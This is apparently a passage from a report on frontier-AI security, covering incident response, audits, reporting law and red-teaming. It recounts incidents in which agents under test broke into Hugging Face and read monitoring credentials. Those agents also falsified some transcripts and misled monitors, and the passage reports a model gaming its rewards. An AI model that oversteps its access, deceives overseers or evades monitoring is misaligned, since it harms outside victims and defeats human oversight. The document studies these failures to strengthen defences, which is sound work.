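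The record will sometimes have to be vague. METR found that some of Anthropic's redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information they protected. A second vetted auditor could then read the redacted passage and state publicly whether it supports the first auditor's conclusion. The public would still have to trust both auditors, but a mistake by one of them would be more likely to be noticed.

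If a developer doesn't tell the auditor about a failed test, the report won't contain even a redaction to show that a result is missing. Auditors therefore need enough access to search for evidence themselves. The access Anthropic gave the six METR staff should make such searches easier, but the company also has six more accounts to protect.

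## Responding to suspected theft or tampering

An alarm in a data centre rarely makes clear what has happened. Unusual traffic from a weight enclave might come from a thief copying a model, a misaligned model sending out data, or an engineer who moved a checkpoint without telling anyone. The developer has to act before it knows the cause, so it needs a response protocol, meaning rehearsed rules for who does what when staff suspect theft, tampering or escape. *AI Security Priorities* ranks such protocols third for cost-effectiveness among the measures it considers.

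A basic protocol has seven steps.

1. **Detect.** A monitoring tool or an employee raises an alert, and someone on call judges how serious it is.
2. **Decide.** A person named in advance decides whether to stop the affected work.
3. **Contain.** Staff isolate systems, revoke keys and passwords, and pause training.
4. **Preserve.** They copy memory, storage and logs before repairing anything.
5. **Investigate.** They find out when the trouble began and what the intruder reached, copied or changed.
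6. **Report.** The developer tells victims, authorities and auditors.
7. **Recover.** Staff rebuild systems, return to a checkpoint from before any tampering, and restart work.

The order is less strict in practice, because the developer may have to warn a victim on the first day and preserve evidence while still cutting off the intruder.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the July 2026 incident in which its models, during a hacking test, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent (a model working with software tools) was exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test, and the on-call staff advised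 that there was no need to stop it.

On 5 July, after an internal software service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Testing resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC the agents were back on the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The leaders who handled the crash had not understood that agents were coordinating through messages, although another team had seen some of this coordination in May.

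Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the tests. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, about eight weeks after its staff saw the first signs.

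OpenAI's tools and staff raised enough alarms, but the company had no rule for sending the separate observations to one person with the authority to stop the tests.

### Who can stop the work

OpenAI is now writing such rules. Its plan sets severity levels and specifies which teams must take part and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. When its monitoring of models' reasoning raises an alert of the highest severity, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

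This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself. The 30-minute rule would have helped if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. It might also have changed the decision on 27 June, when responders knew the activity was real but let it continue.

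Stopping work is expensive, but probably less expensive than the person on call thinks. Suppose a training run costs $78 million and lasts 90 days, or about $36,000 an hour. A four-hour pause then costs about $144,000. Even if losing the weights cost the developer only the price of the run, the pause would be worthwhile if it had more than about a 0.2% chance of preventing a theft.

A hostile state could set off false alarms to slow a developer down. The developer can limit the damage by pausing only the affected systems at first and keeping count of false alarms. It also makes sense to let any responder stop a run but require a senior person from outside the training team to approve the restart, because that team has the most to gain from restarting early.

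Some responses have to happen faster than a person can act. After its own incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action before it runs if a model appears to be escaping a test, then ends the task and alerts a human (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully automatic in severe cases. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but that monitoring was not running on these tests.

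### Acting fast without destroying the evidence

Switching a machine off is often the quickest way to stop an intruder, but it erases the contents of the machine's memory. Rebuilding the machine can erase any evidence left on it. But if responders leave everything running while they take careful copies, the intruder has more time to steal data or delete traces of the intrusion.

When weights may be leaving, responders should first stop the transfer. They can cut the network connection but leave the machine switched on, then copy its memory and storage before repairing it. A cap on the rate of outgoing data gives them more time to cut the connection. At 1 gigabyte per second, a thief could take the hypothetical 2-terabyte model from the discussion of weight enclaves in about 33 minutes, so even a rule requiring responders to cut the connection within 30 minutes would leave almost no margin.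 At 1 megabyte per second, the thief would have less than a thousandth of the file by then.

OpenAI's repair on 5 July illustrates this conflict. The rebuild cleared the agents' messages from the live service. The company had kept the old storage, so the evidence may have survived, but tests resumed before the people in charge had understood it. A protocol should require somebody to read the preserved evidence and explain the cause before anyone approves a restart.

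Containment also depends on knowing where every checkpoint is. OpenAI had locked the weights of the affected family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. It stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, then moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the copies researchers had been using. A complete list of checkpoints, kept up to date before any incident, would make containment quicker.

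Keys need the same treatment. During the July incident, agents in a later test regained administrator access with key material left over from earlier activity. If a signing key may have leaked, the developer should replace it and distrust every signature made with it since the earliest date it could have leaked. Hashes that an auditor received before that date remain useful.

### A stolen copy cannot be recalled

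A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights the way it can reset a stolen password. Changing the encryption keys after the theft protects only the copies the developer still controls.

If the stolen file was encrypted and the key never leaked, the thief cannot use the file for as long as the encryption holds. Investigators should therefore establish early whether the key was in the same place as the weights. If they cannot tell from the logs, the developer should plan as though the thief can read the file.

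After a confirmed theft, the developer can still try to reduce the harm that the copy can do. It can tell governments which dangerous tasks the model can help with, ask hosting companies to remove public copies, and warn the people most likely to be attacked. Removing public copies may stop casual users, but it will do little against a state that keeps its copy secret. If the model is good at hacking, the developer can also let defenders use the original to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI (2026) announced in its first disclosure that it had done something similar for Hugging Face, admitting it to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to OpenAI's models, although nobody had stolen weights in that case.

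### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of the company's own records, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents in which a model had entered an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April.

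Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the three victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake.

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had not covered and found a fourth incident, from January. It then ran a much wider search over about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those transcripts. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

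| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Main records |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research systems | May to July | OpenAI staff in late May, then its monitoring from 27 June | Preserved storage, agents' messages and transcripts |
| Hugging Face's systems | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | More than 17,000 logged actions |
| Three incidents involving Claude | From April | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 141,006 test runs |
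| Fourth incident involving Claude | January | Anthropic, in August | Transcripts that the first search had missed |

Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest incident, which happened in January, and could still find it then because it had kept the test transcripts. If it had deleted them after three months, the incident would probably have stayed unknown, since the company was not watching those tests closely at the time.

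Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside partners until it had new rules for them. Partners must now check that the test environment is sealed before each test, tell the model which systems it may access, and monitor it throughout. Anthropic also moved its own riskier tests to more strongly isolated environments.

### Investigating when the suspect can edit the records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI agents to analyse a log of thousands of automated actions, finishing in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

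A developer should choose and test such a tool before it needs one. If it suspects its own model, it should use a different model for at least part of the analysis.

*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes a timeline that Hugging Face later published. That timeline covers about 17,600 actions that investigators recovered from the agents' own logs on another service. Such records are valuable, but a capable model may be able to change what it leaves in them.

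In the OpenAI case, the company brought in two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who spent six days on its premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. All the falsifications they saw were small, but an auditor who trusted those transcripts would have been wrong about some of what the agents did. Investigators need to compare a model's transcripts with network and server logs that the model could not write to.

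A model's explanations can mislead investigators even when nobody has edited them. Anthropic tested newer monitors on its incidents and found that those that read transcripts afterwards would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's surroundings as simulated and its behaviour as therefore harmless. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

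The outside investigation of OpenAI was also narrower than its title might suggest. It did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems or the company's response. The public depends on OpenAI's own account and the advisers it hired, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to judge how well it responded. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI gave them more complete data when they pointed out gaps.

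METR has called for companies to log such incidents systematically and for independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets these requests. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

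### When developers have to report

Reporting rules differ most on whether a theft of weights must be reported before anyone has been hurt. California and New York require a report of stolen or altered weights only if the incident results in death or bodily injury. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats the removal of weights as a serious security breach with its own reporting deadline.

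| Rules | Weight incidents that count | Usual deadline | Urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Unauthorised access, alteration or removal that results in death or bodily injury | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours after the developer establishes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition |
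| EU Code of Practice | Serious security breaches, including removal of weights by a person or by the model itself | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law's whistleblower provisions define a weights incident more broadly, to include property damage or loss, according to the text on FindLaw.

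JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes an earlier, broader version of New York's law, under which compromised weights could count as a reportable incident if they gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended law, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, requires actual injury. Under the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

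The narrow definition spares officials many reports about minor intrusions. But a foreign government could steal a frontier model and use it quietly for a year without triggering either state's rule on weights. By the time somebody was hurt, the authorities would have lost the months in which a warning was most useful. The EU's approach is better suited to weight theft because the loss can't be reversed.

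These rules do not clearly cover the 2026 break-outs. None of the companies reported a death, an injury or a theft of weights. California's clause on deception might apply to agents that falsified their transcripts, but a developer could argue that the agents did so inside a test or that the risk of catastrophe had not materially increased. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot easily find out how a company interpreted the clause.

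By mid-October the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

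### Returning to a checkpoint from before the tampering

If somebody may have altered a model during training, the developer has to decide which earlier checkpoint to return to. The date of the alert is a poor guide, because the intruder may have arrived much earlier. Suppose the alert comes on day 60 of a 90-day run and investigators find that the intruder had access from day 41. The last safe checkpoint is from day 40, and repeating 20 days of a $78 million run would cost about $17 million. If investigators cannot date the intrusion, the developer may have to restart the run from the beginning.

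Developers do return to earlier checkpoints when they have a good enough reason. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. The company returned to a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks so that the model would not learn it again. There was no intruder, but a developer recovering from tampering must also fix the training material, because the new run will learn from any poisoned data still in the dataset.

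The developer should keep the suspect checkpoints in an enclave, where investigators can compare them with the safe ones. It also has to trace every model derived from them. OpenAI trained its main July model during the period when agents could exchange messages and reach the internet without permission, and the company believes the training may have reinforced some of this behaviour. Any model derived from that one could have inherited the behaviour.

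### Telling auditors which findings no longer hold

A developer can do all of this and still leave a false audit report in circulation. The California and New York reporting rules require developers to report incidents to state offices, but not to their auditors. The audit contract should require the developer to tell its auditor once it has good reason to suspect an incident. An auditor who learns of a theft only after a two-month investigation may have published a new report in the meantime.

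The notice should give the earliest and latest possible dates of the incident, the models and records it may have affected, and what the developer still does not know. The auditor can then review each of its findings.

| Earlier finding | If someone may have stolen the weights | If someone may have altered the model or its records |
|---|---|---|
| The filters stop most dangerous requests from customers | Stands for customers, but the auditor should say that it does not cover the thief | Suspended until the auditor repeats the test |
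| The model cannot carry out a dangerous task even without filters | Stands for the copy as stolen, but not if the thief trains it further | Suspended until the auditor tests a verified checkpoint |
| The developer removed certain documents from the training data | Stands | Suspended until someone checks the data against a trusted hash |
| The developer's security would stop this kind of attacker | Withdrawn if the theft is confirmed, and suspended until then | The same, if the finding covered tampering |

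Dates can narrow this work. If the tampering cannot have begun before 8 May, test results that the auditor received and hashed in April are safe. Evidence of what an intruder failed to do also helps. In July, agents replaced a component that other tests at OpenAI could have loaded, but the company found no evidence that any of those tests had loaded it. An auditor who could check the logs might keep the results of the other tests.

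Sometimes the police or the developer will want the auditor to stay silent while an intruder is still active. The auditor can agree to withhold the details for a fixed period, but should not issue or renew a conclusion that it has reason to doubt. Customers who rely on the report need at least a public note that the finding is "suspended pending new information", which reveals little.

Anthropic's September assessment is a good model for such corrections. In July the company had called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, partly because the models repeatedly wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it identified biased reasoning and recklessness as forms of misalignment in the models. It restated its earlier claim, explained why that claim was too strong and what had changed its view, and added the fourth incident.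 A correction should also appear at the top of the original report, because someone who read only the July post would still have the wrong incident count and diagnosis.

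## Testing security in practice

A year without a known breach is weak evidence of good security, because a capable intruder can go unnoticed for longer than that. A security auditor therefore looks for weaknesses before an attacker uses them. The audit starts with documents, then covers machines and people, and ends with attacks the developer has authorised. *AI Security Priorities* points out that security standards for AI have multiplied while auditors and regulators still lack practical ways to check whether companies follow them. For now, an auditor has to adapt the stages of an ordinary security audit.

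| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agree the scope and the attacker | Which places and threats the conclusion covers | How secure the excluded places are |
| Read policies | What staff are supposed to do | Whether they do it |
| Check settings | How the sampled machines are set up today | How the other machines are set up, or how these were last month |
| Interview staff | Where daily practice departs from policy | Anything that staff do not know or will not tell |
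| Attack with permission | That a way in exists, if the team finds one | That no way in exists, if the team fails |
| Try to move a stand-in file | Whether known routes out are closed, and how soon somebody notices | Whether an untested route is open |
| Visit sites at short notice | How guards and doors work on an ordinary day | Whether somebody altered a chip before delivery |
| Rehearse a breach | Whether the right people act in time | How they would cope with weeks of real confusion |
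| Retest repairs | Whether a particular repair works | Whether other weaknesses remain |

### Agreeing the scope and the attacker

A narrow scope can guarantee a good audit result before testing begins. Suppose an audit finds nothing wrong with a developer's main weight enclave, but a rented data centre holds another copy of the weights under weaker protection. A thief would target that copy. The auditor should start from a complete list of checkpoints and where they are stored, and the audit report should name every location left out.

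The two sides also have to agree on what kind of attacker to test against, because "hackers" is too vague. The auditor can compare its own test with RAND's SL3 attacker, a team of ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues contains many of the controls to check for a developer aiming at SL5. Some have a clear pass mark. For example, the encryption devices that link sites need at least Level 3 validation under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The cap on outgoing data has no pass mark yet, so the auditor and the developer have to agree on a number before the test, because otherwise any cap will pass.

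Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security standards, so meeting every requirement in the draft would not by itself put a company at SL5.

### Settings and the limits of sampling

An auditor can derive a test from each written policy. If the policy requires two people to approve every access to weights, the auditor can search the access log for entries with only one approver. The auditor should also compare that log with the storage system's record of who opened the files, because someone who bypassed the approval system would not appear in the access log.

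A large developer has too many systems to examine one by one, so auditors often check a random sample. The formula for random checks of training steps also applies here. If 5% of the systems are misconfigured, 59 random checks have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%, of finding at least one. The table applies the same 59 checks to a developer with 10,000 systems.

| Faulty systems among 10,000 | Chance that 59 random checks find at least one |
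|---|---|
| 500 | About 95% |
| 100 | About 45% |
| 10 | About 6% |
| 1 | 0.59% |

Random sampling is a good way to find carelessness but seldom catches deliberate concealment. Carelessness usually affects many machines, because engineers copy the same faulty settings from one to the next. Someone who wants to hide something may need only one machine, and an auditor would have to check 9,500 out of 10,000 machines to have a 95% chance of finding it.

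If all 59 sampled systems pass, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the systems are misconfigured, but almost 500 could still be faulty. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would have to check 299 systems and find no faults.

If the developer leaves the hidden machine off its inventory, no sample will include it. The auditor can look for such machines by comparing the inventory with records that other teams keep, such as purchase invoices and lists of network connections.

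The auditor should check all of the most important machines rather than a sample of them. For example, if 40 of the 10,000 systems can reach the weights, the auditor can check all 40 and sample the rest. Weight enclaves make this easier by limiting how many systems have access. The auditor, not the developer, should choose the sample, and should copy the settings immediately, before anyone has time to correct them.

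### Talking to the people who do the work

An engineer might tell an auditor that because approvals take two days, the team keeps a shared account for emergencies. That account would not appear in any policy, and an auditor checking a sample of settings could easily miss it. Junior staff, contractors and the night shift are more likely to know about such workarounds than the managers who wrote the policy.

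Auditors often learn more by watching a task than by asking about it. They can sit beside an engineer who is requesting access to weights, then ask the approver what they checked. They can also review past decisions. If approvers granted all 400 of last year's requests, most of them within a minute, two-person approval has probably become a formality.

Honest staff can still mislead an auditor. During the months when Linwei Ding was uploading files, Google employees could truthfully have told an auditor that the company logged file transfers, without knowing that the logs already contained evidence of a theft.

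### Attacking with permission

A red team's result is clearest when the attack succeeds. If testers reach the weights, the developer has a serious weakness, whatever its policies require. A failed attack is harder to interpret because a larger effort might have succeeded. Five testers working for four weeks put in 20 person-weeks. Ten criminals working for six months would put in about 260, or 13 times as much.

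According to *AI Security Priorities*, developers can generally hire commercial teams to imitate the attackers at SL3 and some of those at SL4, though often at a high price. No commercial service can fully simulate the state operations that SL5 is meant to stop. To make up for this, the paper suggests giving testers a head start, such as an insider's login, entry to the building, full knowledge of the system, or the kind of network access that a state could gain through a flaw nobody else knows about.

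With that help, a small team can examine what would happen after a state got past the outer defences. The auditor then has to word the result carefully. The finding that "testers with an engineer's login failed to reach the weights in six weeks" is useful, but it doesn't measure how easily a state could get the login.

The paper also recommends that red-team specifications state the budget and the person-years of expert work. Under vague rules, a company could underfund the team, forbid its most useful methods and still claim to have passed. A team forbidden to deceive staff, for instance, cannot learn whether staff would resist deception. Developers have good reasons for some limits, because a careless tester could crash a training run or leave a new weakness. The auditor should list each restriction beside the result it affects.

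Government teams could run better tests than commercial ones, because they can draw on intelligence about how hostile states operate. But the developer would be giving one government a detailed list of its own security weaknesses, so both sides would need to agree beforehand on who may see the findings.

In purple-teaming, attackers and defenders work together and discuss each step as it happens. Defenders learn faster this way, but they cannot show that they would have noticed the attack unaided. An auditor therefore needs some tests that the security team does not know about. One senior person outside that team should know about them, so that nobody mistakes a test for a real attack and calls the police or stops a $78 million training run.

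### Trying to move a stand-in file

Testers should not remove real weights, even to prove that they can, because doing so would create another copy that someone could steal. They can instead use a file of random numbers with the same size and format as a checkpoint. The developer places this file in the weight enclave with the same labels and permissions as a real checkpoint, and authorised testers try to get it out. Without those labels, the developer's controls might treat the file as ordinary data, and the test would prove very little.

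The auditor can measure how much of the file leaves and how long it takes anyone to notice, without waiting for the whole file to transfer. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, at most 3.6 gigabytes should get out in an hour. If 50 gigabytes get out in that time, the cap does not work as the developer described. If 3.6 gigabytes leave without an alarm, the cap works but the monitoring has missed the transfer, and a real thief might be able to continue for the 23 days needed to take 2 terabytes.

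If nothing leaves, the auditor knows only that the routes it tried were closed. A thief might still carry out a drive.

### Visits, rehearsals and repairs

A developer that knows the date of an inspection can bring in extra guards. Surprise visits avoid this, but the SL5 draft does not let unknown visitors simply walk into a Red Zone. The developer could vet several inspectors months ahead and let the auditor choose the day. Once inside, the inspectors could set off an alarm and time the guards' response against the draft's five-minute limit, or compare serial numbers in the racks with the inventory.

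*AI Security Priorities* describes a stronger arrangement from the nuclear industry, where the US regulator keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site and also sends visiting teams. A resident inspector at an AI data centre would see how the site runs between visits, but might grow too friendly with the staff after a few years, so the auditor should rotate inspectors. The paper also recommends continuous checks that security controls still work, which could catch a change made the week after an audit.

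A breach rehearsal tests the developer's response protocol. Talking through a hypothetical theft can show whether managers know the rules, and a live drill can show whether the person on call can reach someone with authority to stop a run at night. The auditor could also recreate OpenAI's difficulty in summer 2026 by giving several teams different pieces of one incident and seeing whether anyone puts them together. Staff who suspect a drill may stop work more readily than in a real emergency, so a fast response in rehearsal is only modest evidence of how they would respond to a real breach.

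The paper suggests deadlines for repairing weaknesses found at any stage, based on their severity, such as two weeks for urgent ones and four for high-priority ones. After a repair, testers should repeat the original attack and look for the same flaw elsewhere, because the developer may have repaired only one server out of hundreds. They should also report weaknesses they noticed but could not exploit, since a more skilled attacker might succeed. If the same kind of flaw keeps coming back, the developer may have to redesign part of the system.

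### Certificates and tests against a named attacker

Many technology companies show customers a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. The accountants who prepare a SOC 2 report follow standards set by the AICPA, their American professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. For ISO 27001, a certification body checks that the company has assessed its risks, chosen controls to deal with them and keeps reviewing both.

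| | SOC 2 or ISO 27001 | Test against a named attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the company run its chosen controls properly? | Can this attacker reach the weights? |
| What sets the difficulty | Largely the company's own scope and choice of controls | The attacker's assumed skill, time and money |
| Usual evidence | Documents, settings and samples of records | Attempts to break in |
| Main weakness | A company can pass and still be open to a state | A weak team can fail where a real attacker would succeed |

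Certificates are still useful because the examination can turn up forgotten accounts, overdue reviews and other carelessness that both criminals and states exploit. A developer that cannot pass the examination is unlikely to keep out an intelligence agency. But neither certificate places a company on RAND's scale, so a safety auditor cannot use either one to decide which potential thieves a finding should take into account.

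Some newer products add technical tests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly tests of AI agents. Quarterly retesting suits AI products that change every few weeks. However, the tests cover how agents behave, and an agent can behave well even if its weights are poorly protected.

Any scoring system also gives companies a reason to raise their scores without improving their security. If a certificate required a developer to repair 95% of urgent flaws within two weeks, the developer could raise its score by calling fewer flaws urgent. *AI Security Priorities* warns about such box-ticking and recommends that auditors test what a company has built as well as read its documents.

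### What developers have published about outside tests

Developers have told the public fairly little about how their security is tested. OpenAI has disclosed that it undergoes SOC 2 evaluations, but the public learned of the December ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic from a newspaper.

In October 2026, METR, an outside evaluator, reported that it had tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents and found gaps. The result is relevant to whether OpenAI would notice a misbehaving model, but much less so to whether a foreign agency could steal the model's weights.

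A developer could publish more about its security tests without helping attackers. It could report who the testers were, what kind of attacker they imitated, how many person-weeks they spent, what access they started with, and how many serious weaknesses remain open. Readers could then tell a month-long attempt by experts from a two-day scan. The developer could keep the details of each weakness private until it had fixed that weakness.

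### How experts ranked audit protocols

The 2026 paper *AI Security Priorities* offers some evidence on the value of better audit methods. Researchers from RAND and the security company Irregular interviewed five experts and drew up about 60 possible projects. They then held a workshop with 14 people, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, who added ideas and rated each project's importance. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and the researchers searched public sources for similar work already under way.

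Better protocols for auditing AI companies and systems came seventh in importance. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness as

importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1)).

Audit protocols scored 1.74 on this measure, second only to a shared library of security guidance at 2.29. The summary's list of the ten most cost-effective priorities omits audit protocols and ranks specifications for top-tier red-teaming second, though an appendix discloses the omission. Both rankings support work on testing, since red-teaming is one way to audit security.

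The exact rankings are not very reliable. Expert participants rated importance from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted those ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 to match the wording of the scoring guide. One participant changing a 4 to a 5 would add 90 points to a project's total. If all 14 participants rated the audit protocols project, that change would raise its average from 36.83 to about 43.3 and move it from seventh to fourth. Participants also disagreed somewhat more about audit protocols than about the average project.

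The researchers may also have missed some existing projects, because much security testing happens under confidentiality agreements. If the true value of "existing projects + 1" were twice as high and the other scores stayed the same, the score for audit protocols would fall to 0.87 and their rank to fourth, which would still be good among 68 candidates. The paper is reasonable evidence that experts want better audits, but weak evidence that audits should be funded before, for example, incident response.

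Some of the paper's twelve authors also stand to gain from its recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security audits to frontier developers and governments, and two of those three own shares in it. Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. A fourth author co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. The paper discloses these interests and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand both companies' markets. RAND told its peer reviewers about the interests and asked them to look for bias in the method.

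These precautions make the ranking more credible. Outside experts supplied the scores, but people with a commercial interest helped decide how those experts would be questioned. A repeat of the exercise by researchers without such an interest would be more convincing.

### Whether good scores mean fewer breaches

The most important gap in the evidence is how well audits work. *AI Security Priorities* calls for studies of whether security assessments find real weaknesses, whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether companies with good scores have fewer incidents. Until researchers do these studies for AI companies, a high score will rest mainly on expert judgement.

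Counting breaches would be a very slow way to find out whether security scores predict theft. Suppose companies with good scores suffer a theft in 5% of years and companies with poor scores in 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 430 years of company records in each group. With three companies in each group, collecting those records would take more than 140 years, even if every theft were discovered.

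Researchers could learn much faster by planting known weaknesses in a test network and asking several audit teams to find them. If one team found 18 of 20 and another found 6, customers would have a reason to prefer the first. Two teams with similar totals might have found different weaknesses, and a developer would then benefit from hiring both. The experiment would expose audits that miss obvious problems, though it would not measure how well an audit prevents theft by a state.

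### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, will be the largest test of outside auditing so far. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord contains no dates, but Stan lists those that the White House announced in December.

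| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

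Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts early could help make the standards testable, but would then be checking the company against rules the auditor had helped write.

Weight security does not appear to be part of the auditors' required work. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord's four layers of control. The first requires companies to monitor what their models can do, in areas such as hacking and biological threats, and to stop models from entering other systems. In the second, an internal team checks these controls. In the third, an outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". In the fourth, a board committee receives the reports. None of these passages mentions protecting weights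 from theft. The Jerusalem Post describes the auditor's task only as "to monitor model safety".

To confirm that monitoring works as intended, an auditor has to know whether an intruder or a model could alter the monitoring records, so a sensible reading of the job would include checking how those records are protected. It probably would not include checking whether the weights are protected against a foreign agency, because a company's monitoring of its models could work perfectly while someone copied the weights.

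A company can add weight security to its auditor's contract, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. If an audit leaves out weight security, the omission should be prominent in the report. Otherwise, a customer who reads that an outside auditor approved a model's safety controls may assume that the auditor also checked the security of its weights.

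### Independence and who pays

Desai points out that the accord asks for an independent auditor without defining independence, setting qualifications or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments and would benefit from rules requiring them. The criticism is still fair, because a company could hire the same firm to design its controls and then audit them.

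A less obvious conflict arises when the developer pays the auditor and can choose another one next year, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the developer happy. The auditor may soften a finding or accept a narrow scope without being told to. Financial auditors have the same problem. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts the consulting services that auditors can sell to companies they audit and requires lead audit partners to rotate.

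*AI Security Priorities* recommends similar protections for AI, along with outside reviews of audit quality and government powers to make spot checks. It also suggests paying red teams bonuses for finding weaknesses, since a team on a fixed fee earns the same whether it searches thoroughly or stops early. An outside party would need to judge how severe each weakness is, or testers might report dozens of trivial flaws to increase their pay.

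The board committee that receives the auditor's reports could also hire the auditor and set the fee, which would be better than leaving both to the security managers whose work is being audited. But the company would still be paying the auditor. Developers could instead contribute to a common fund that assigns auditors, so that no auditor would lose its next contract by upsetting one company. Somebody independent would have to run the fund, and the companies would probably object to having no say in who enters their buildings.

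Independence matters for the standards as well as the auditors. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for contributing to the SL5 draft. They had good reason to consult people who run these systems, and many others contributed, including former government officials. But a company that helps write a test may favour requirements it can already meet, so people outside the industry should have the final say on what counts as passing.

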